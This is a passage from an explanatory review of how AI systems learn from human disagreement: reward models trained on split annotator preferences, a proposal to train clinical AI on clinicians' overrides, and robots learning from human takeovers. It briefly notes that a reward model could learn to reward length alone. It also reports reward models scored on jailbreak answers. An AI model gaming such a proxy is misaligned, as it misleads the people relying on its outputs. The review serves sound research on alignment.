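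The lawyers' choices matched the majority of their colleagues' choices 66.2% of the time, but they may have shared a bias toward longer documents. The better documents were usually longer. When the researchers made the better document the shorter one in some pairs, they estimated that length was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for the better documents. A longer legal document may well be more thorough, so preferring it isn't necessarily a mistake. But a reward model trained on such choices could learn to reward length alone.

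### Distributions of scores

One remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer, much as soft labels keep the range of annotators' answers. Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict an average score and a spread. These models identified the preferred answer as accurately as ordinary reward models (both 66% on MultiPref) and were better at detecting when annotators were split, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A version that predicted the share of annotators giving each rating from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. That is better than guessing, but still too low to rely on for any single pair.

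A single average and spread can't represent two opposing camps, because the average may be a score that nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a method that predicts a distribution of scores, which can have several peaks. On the split HelpSteer2 data, its predictions were closer to people's ratings than single scores were, and they had several peaks more often for polarised answers.

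Comparisons alone also say little about the spread. If two answers' scores follow independent bell curves with averages μ and spreads σ, the probability that A wins depends on

(μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²).

The same choices can fit either mild disagreement on a narrow scale or strong disagreement on a wide one, because doubling every average score and every spread leaves the predicted choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this problem by adding rough quality labels, such as good, normal or bad, for individual answers. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting ratings as well as comparisons, because ratings would supply similar information directly.

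A developer who knows the exact distribution of users' preferences still has to decide what the chatbot should say. If 40% of users will dislike an answer, the developer can give it to everyone, give different users different answers, or find out more.

### Separate models for groups or individuals

If people hold firm opposing preferences about length or style, a chatbot can give each of them what they want. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) surveys programs that predict a separate answer for each annotator from a numerical description of the person and the item. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a simpler structure, in which everyone shares a few basic scoring functions *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on, and person *n* has their own weights:

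score for person *n* = *w*ₙ₁*V*₁ + *w*ₙ₂*V*₂ + …

Suppose *V*₁ rewards brevity and *V*₂ rewards detail. A short answer scores 1 on *V*₁ and 0 on *V*₂, and a long answer scores the reverse. Someone who gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1 prefers the short answer by 0.8 points, and someone who gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8 prefers the long one by 0.6. The program only has to learn a few weights for each new person, so it needs fewer comparisons than training a separate model would. The researchers then use the personal models as a jury that votes on what the language model should do.

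Personal models work only if people have stable preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many don't. Decades of survey research show that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that small changes in wording can reverse their answers. In the nearly indifferent version of the 60% example, a personal model would learn from choices the annotator made almost at random.

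### Rules for which differences to keep

Ghafouri and colleagues propose sorting answers before deciding how to use them. Developers would repeat questions, reword them and change the order of the options, then treat the results differently:

- If someone has no real preference, exclude the answer or give it less weight.
- If someone forms a preference on the spot, improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously.
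- If the question or the interface produced the answer, fix it or screen the annotators.
- If the preference is genuine, keep it, including any disagreement with other people.

The choice of which annotators to exclude can change the results substantially. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing people at random would also flip some close votes, so these figures don't prove that the remaining labels were better. The inconsistency was also biased in one direction, so excluding these annotators could remove a point of view along with the noise.

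Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency has limits as a test. One annotator may always interpret "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both would pass every repeat test, though they are answering different questions. In that case, developers should clarify the question before building a separate model for each annotator.

### Asking the user

A chatbot can sometimes resolve a disagreement by asking what the user meant. About a fifth of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues studied involved an unclear request, and missing context more than doubled the odds that HealthBench physicians would disagree. If the user had said which kind of database pretence they wanted, the annotators would have had less to disagree about.

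But current methods of evaluation can discourage models from asking clarifying questions. Developers often use one language model to judge another, and Zhang and colleagues found that such a judge gave clarifying questions an average of 6.94 out of 10, compared with 8.48 for answers that covered several interpretations. Covering several interpretations may be more convenient when there are only two or three, but it is a poor substitute for asking when a patient wants to know a safe dose and hasn't mentioned age, weight or other medicines. Physicians also split on 30% of cases in the part of HealthBench about seeking more context, the highest rate of its seven parts.

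### Where a single standard is needed

None of this justifies adapting facts to users' preferences. If 40% of annotators prefer an answer with a wrong sum, they probably missed the mistake or liked the style, and a personal model that learned this preference would give them more wrong sums. Professionals also seem to disagree less about facts. In *FrontierFinance*, graders rarely disagreed about whether the numbers were right, but they did disagree about whether the financial models were easy to check and maintain. A developer can therefore require correct figures in every answer and still let users choose the layout.

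The argument for a single safety standard is different, because the people at risk may not be the ones giving feedback. Someone who wants instructions for making a poison may firmly and consistently prefer a complete answer, but the feedback doesn't include the intended victim's preference.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested what happens when a reward model combines safety with other aims. They trained the model on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling it which criterion each annotator had used. They then gave it pairs of answers to jailbreaks, requests designed to trick a chatbot into producing something harmful.

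| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Chose the more helpful answer to ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, with a distribution of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, judging answers by their worst likely score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution helped only after the researchers added a rule for using it. The rule in the last row judges each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores, so strong objections from a small minority can give an answer a low rating. That is a sensible precaution against poison recipes, but for jokes or bean recipes it would favour whatever offended nobody.

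People disagree about where harm begins, so a single standard also raises the question of who should set it. Developers might, for instance, choose to refuse whenever any annotator considers a request unsafe. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges tend to penalise such a policy. When annotators had split between an answer that complied and one that refused, the judge chose the one that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. But many disagreements about safety are narrower. In a fifth of the MultiPref splits, both answers were refusals, and the annotators disagreed only about how the chatbot should refuse.

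## A proposal to train clinical AI on clinicians' overrides

A clinician who rejects an algorithm's recommendation and does something else has chosen between two options, much like an annotator comparing two chatbot answers. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose training clinical AI on these choices. They treat each override as a preference for the clinician's action over the recommended one, and reject the usual view that overrides are failures to be minimised. Their proposal covers long-term conditions such as heart failure and diabetes, where a clinician sees the same patients for years.

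The authors work at Altitude, a company building such a system. They developed the proposal while running the system in clinics, but the paper contains no results. They say validation is under way.

### What the system would record

For every recommendation, the system would store the patient's condition, the recommendation, the clinician's response (accept, modify or reject), the action the clinician took, who the clinician was, how insurers pay the clinic, and what later happened to the patient, such as their blood pressure after 30 days or a hospital stay within 90. Singh and colleagues estimate that a clinician with 200 patients would respond to 400 to 600 recommendations a week, so 50 clinicians could produce at least 500,000 records in six months.

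The list includes the payment contract because the proposal lets the value of an action depend on it. A clinic paid per visit gains from referring a patient to a cardiologist, while one paid for good results gains from starting treatment at once. The model's standard for the right decision is therefore partly financial, which patients might not welcome.

The proposal sorts overrides into five types, each with its own remedy.

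| Type | Reason for the override | Example | What the system should update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician has private information | The patient admits to skipping a medicine | Its description of the patient |
| Judgment | The clinician has the same facts and disagrees | An experienced doctor rejects a drug because the patient's potassium is high | The reward model, which scores possible actions |
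| Workflow | The clinician agrees but lacks time, staff or tools | There is no time to counsel the patient until next week | Nothing |
| Protocol | A rule of the clinic takes precedence | A cardiologist has to approve the treatment | Its description of the clinic's rules |
| Capability | The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to act on the advice | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on the drug | Its estimate of that clinician's capability |

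Clinicians wouldn't label their overrides by type, so a program would have to estimate the type from the clinician's past overrides, the alternative she chose, any reason she gave and what her colleagues did. For example, if 85% of the most capable clinicians accept a recommendation that she rejects, the program would treat a lack of capability as the more likely reason. The program could easily misjudge junior clinicians who have private information. Allegheny's junior screeners used such information as well as senior ones did.

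Singh and colleagues consider modified recommendations the most useful responses. Suppose the system recommends 10 mg of a drug and the clinician prescribes 5 mg. The record shows that she prefers 5 mg to 10 mg, that she agrees with the choice of drug, and that the dose should be lower. If she rejects the drug and refers the patient, the system still has both the rejected option and the preferred one, but it has less information about how to improve the recommendation. If it doesn't record what she did instead, it has only the option she rejected.

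A modification can also mislead, because people often settle on a number between their own estimate and an algorithm's. A clinician who would have chosen 2 mg on her own might prescribe 5 mg after seeing a higher recommendation, and the system would then treat that compromise as her real preference.

### Suppression bias

The paper's main example is SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that cut the risk of hospitalization for heart failure by about 26%. Guidelines recommend them, but some primary care clinicians have never started a patient on one and refer patients to a cardiologist instead, which delays treatment.

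Suppose a drug is the right choice, but 70% of clinicians decline to start it and refer the patient instead because they lack experience with it. A model that gives every clinician's decision equal weight will learn that referral is better, and the system will stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. It is most likely with valuable but difficult treatments, where clinicians could benefit most from advice.

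Under the proposal, the preferred response is to help the clinician. The system might show a nurse practitioner that the patient's kidney function and potassium are within the safe range, along with a suggested starting dose and when to repeat the blood tests. Without that help, referring the patient may be the safer decision, even when the recommendation is right for the patient.

### Weighting clinicians by capability

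To prevent suppression bias, the proposal gives more weight to clinicians with more skill in the relevant area of medicine. The weight is

β = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × capability,

where capability runs from 0 to 1 and *b*₀ ensures that everyone's responses count for something. In the Bradley-Terry formula that also underlies chatbot training, β multiplies the difference between the two actions' scores. The model therefore treats a capable clinician's choices as more reliable.

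In a plain weighted vote, the 30% who accept the heart drug prevail only if each of their responses weighs more than 7/3 (about 2.33) times as much as a response from the other 70%. Singh and colleagues assign a capability of about 0.2 to the clinicians who decline the drug. Suppose those who accept it have the maximum capability of 1.

| *b*₀ | *b*₁ | Weight of each acceptance | Weight of each override | Weighted share for the drug |
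|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 42% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 54% |

With *b*₀ at 1, *b*₁ has to be above 2.5. If the clinicians who accept have a capability of only 0.6, *b*₁ has to be above 10. The paper doesn't propose values for *b*₀ or *b*₁.

The paper's full training formula lets a minority prevail more easily than a plain vote does because it uses β twice, once inside the Bradley-Terry formula and again as a multiplier on each response. Which action scores higher depends on β squared, so the 30% need a β only about 1.53 times that of the other 70% (the square root of 7/3). With *b*₀ and *b*₁ both at 1, the ratio is 1.67 and the drug scores higher. But this works only if the system has correctly identified the capable clinicians.

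### How the system would estimate capability

The system would alternate between two steps. It would first hold the reward model fixed and rate each clinician by how well the model predicts her responses. It would then hold the ratings fixed and retrain the reward model, giving more weight to clinicians with high ratings. The Dawid-Skene method for estimating graders' error rates alternates similarly, and both methods fail when most people share a mistake.

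In the first four to eight weeks, the system would weight all overrides equally. If the reward model is trained on the heart-drug responses in that period, it will score referral higher because most clinicians chose it. Clinicians who refer patients will then be rated more capable because their choices match the model's output, and those who start the drug will be rated less capable. If their ratings are 0.9 and 0.2, with *b*₀ at 1 and *b*₁ at 4, their weights are 4.6 and 1.8. The correction then makes suppression bias worse by raising the weighted share for referral from 70% to 86%.

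Singh and colleagues offer some protection against this by basing early recommendations on medical guidelines and the first capability ratings on each clinician's credentials, experience and specialty. But they want these ratings to be loose guesses that incoming data can quickly change, and those data are the source of the problem. Experience is also an uncertain guide to skill, and it didn't distinguish the better bail judges from the worse ones.

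### Checking the model against patients' outcomes

The proposal addresses this circularity by testing the finished reward model on cases not used to train it. If the actions it scores highly are associated with worse patient outcomes, the proposal calls for discarding it and starting again with stronger assumptions about who is capable. This is the right kind of check, because patients' health doesn't depend on what clinicians believe, but it requires knowing whether an action caused the outcome.

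Suppose the drug cuts hospital stays by a quarter, and the clinicians who are willing to start it mostly see sicker patients.

| | Sicker patients with a hospital stay | Other patients with a hospital stay | All patients with a hospital stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started on the drug | 120 of 800 (15%) | 12 of 200 (6%) | 132 of 1,000 (13.2%) |
| Referred instead | 40 of 200 (20%) | 64 of 800 (8%) | 104 of 1,000 (10.4%) |

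The drug helps both groups, but patients who took it went to hospital more often overall. Anyone relying on that simple comparison would reject a reward model that correctly favours the drug.

Singh and colleagues warn about this and say the system needs established statistical methods, such as comparing treated patients with similar untreated ones. Those methods can adjust for how sick patients are only if the records show it. Context overrides happen because the clinician knows something the records lack, so the check is least reliable for the overrides that may contain the most information. The company could avoid much of this difficulty by randomly choosing which recommendations clinicians see, as Dane County did with its bail printout.

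Some outcomes will also be missing because patients change insurers or get care elsewhere, and records capture deaths and hospital stays better than slow decline. The authors accept that the check could therefore miss the gradual worsening their kind of clinic is supposed to prevent.

### Shared bias, uncritical acceptance and disappearing recommendations

Giving experts extra weight, as the proposal does, could magnify mistakes that experts share. If the most capable clinicians all trained in the same region and learned the same outdated habit, the model would learn that habit faster than if it weighted all clinicians equally. The same could happen with a bias against some group of patients, and the proposal doesn't yet include a fairness safeguard. Singh and colleagues suggest comparing the model with guidelines and with other clinics, since the problem wouldn't show up in its own data.

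Clinicians who accept nearly every recommendation cause a different problem. The paper's example is a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without thinking, so her acceptances contain almost no information. The authors hope to detect such clinicians once outcomes accumulate. Until then, her estimated capability could be very high, because the proposal treats predictable responses as a sign of capability. If the system recommends whatever the reward model scores highest, the model can predict her responses almost perfectly.

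Training on overrides can also make recommendations disappear. Suppose an organisation has trained its clinicians to refer few patients to cardiologists. The clinicians override the system's referral recommendations, the reward model gives those recommendations lower scores, and the system shows them less and less often. Some patients who needed a cardiologist then get worse, but the log contains no rejected recommendation to connect with the harm. Override rates are low and the capability estimates look stable, so the system appears to be working by the usual measures.

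A hospital that hides alerts its doctors usually dismiss runs the same risk. Singh and colleagues propose occasionally showing some low-scoring recommendations, checking the system against guidelines, and tracking what it has stopped recommending. These precautions also matter for suppression bias, because if the system stops recommending the heart drug, clinicians lose the chance to gain experience with it and their capability stays low.

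### Robots that learn from human takeovers

Engineers have tested a similar idea on robots. A person watches the robot work and takes control when something goes wrong, which is a physical form of override. According to an article on Robohub, most robots treat such an intervention as a disturbance. If someone grabs the arm of a robot that is about to spill a drink, the robot resumes the same motion once the person lets go.

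The simplest alternative is to treat the takeover as a correction and copy it. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) trained a driving program this way in *HG-DAgger* and found that it outperformed two older imitation-learning methods, in simulation and in a real vehicle. The program learns only from the moments when the person is in control, so its training leaves out everything it did without interruption.

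Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, also used those uninterrupted moments. They assumed that the robot's actions were good enough as long as nobody intervened, and that its last few actions before a takeover were bad. They compared this method with copying alone, using a one-tenth-scale model car that had to learn a sharp right turn.

| Method | Steps driven by the person | Total steps before it reliably avoided collisions | Jerkiness of the final steering |
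|---|---|---|---|
| Copying takeovers only | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Also using when the person intervened | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

When trained by copying alone, the car learned to avoid collisions sooner, but it kept weaving. Most of its examples were emergency recoveries, so it learned to drive as if it were always recovering.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) went further and treated a takeover as a negative reward. The action just before a takeover scores −1 and every other action scores 0, so the robot learns to avoid situations where people intervene. The paper's example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard, while a car that avoids takeovers learns not to get so close. The person has to intervene at the right moments but doesn't have to be good at the task.

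In one simulated task, a robotic hand had to rotate a pen. The researchers varied the skill of the simulated supervisor and scored each method on a scale where an excellent controller scores 100.

| Supervisor's skill | Copying takeovers | Penalising takeovers | Penalising takeovers at random moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90 | 73 | 88 | 43 |
| About 40 | 60 | 81 | 34 |
| About 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |

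Even a simulated supervisor that could hardly do the task was useful if it intervened at the right times, but most of the benefit disappeared when it intervened at random. This supports the idea that an override can be informative even when the person's own action is poor. But the simulated supervisor could accurately judge when the robot was choosing badly, and real supervisors may not be able to. The researchers also tried the method with a person supervising a real robot, which learned to insert a peg with 100% success and to unfold a cloth with 95%.

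### Judging takeovers by whether the task succeeds

A robot can also learn from takeovers without treating them as correct. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, stored the person's corrections as examples but gave a reward only when a separate program classified camera images as showing the completed task. Their system, HIL-SERL, reached 100% success on tasks such as installing computer memory and assembling a car dashboard, while programs that imitated people averaged 49.7%. Training usually took 1 to 2.5 hours.

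The corrections still mattered. When the researchers replaced them with 200 demonstrations, success fell to 48% for the memory card and 0% for the dashboard. HIL-SERL did less well in a later paper, *Res-HIL* (2026), where it learned three insertion tasks, with success rates of 84% to 100%, but failed to learn either of two tasks with cables.

This is the closest equivalent in robotics to checking clinical AI against patients' outcomes, but it is much easier. The robot can try the same task hundreds of times, and a camera shows within seconds whether the memory card is in its slot. A clinic may wait months to learn a patient's outcome and still not know what caused it.

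### When real people intervene

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) checked in *Q-OIL* whether people intervene in the way these methods assume. Eight people supervised simulated robots in 24 training runs. The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times. People stepped in when the robot had stopped making progress over a longer period. Their corrections were worse than ordinary human demonstrations, and the fully trained robots often did the task a different way.

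If people intervene because progress has stalled, the last action is the wrong thing to penalise. In a further test with four people and two simulated tasks, neither HIL-SERL's approach nor the penalty method learned within the time allowed, while copying had some success. The researchers' own method, which did best, gives the robot a bonus for trying what the person did. It separately estimates whether the task is succeeding, so that the bonus doesn't also reward the mistakes that led to the takeover. On a real robot, its success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of the other methods, though only one person supervised those tests.

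Other researchers have also stopped treating every takeover as good. *ROVE* (2026) treats them as examples of mixed quality because humanoid robots are hard to control remotely. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier system, Sirius, that uses takeovers both as corrections and as evidence of how much people trust the robot.

Methods for training robots also differ in how they treat the moments when nobody intervenes. Copying ignores them, the method of Spencer and colleagues counts them as approval, and the penalty method gives them a higher score than a takeover. In *MILE* (2025), the person decides whether to intervene by predicting whether the robot will fail, so doing nothing may only mean that the person didn't foresee the failure.

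Spencer and colleagues varied how readily a simulated supervisor intervened. Intervening too often wasted effort and kept the car from making mistakes it could learn from, but when the supervisor hardly ever intervened, the car had too little to learn from and failed. The researchers also assume that the supervisor is consistent and had not yet tested an inconsistent one, but a clinic with 50 clinicians has 50 different standards for when to object. A clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations resembles the passive supervisor, and counting her acceptances as approval would teach the system to keep recommending what it already recommends.
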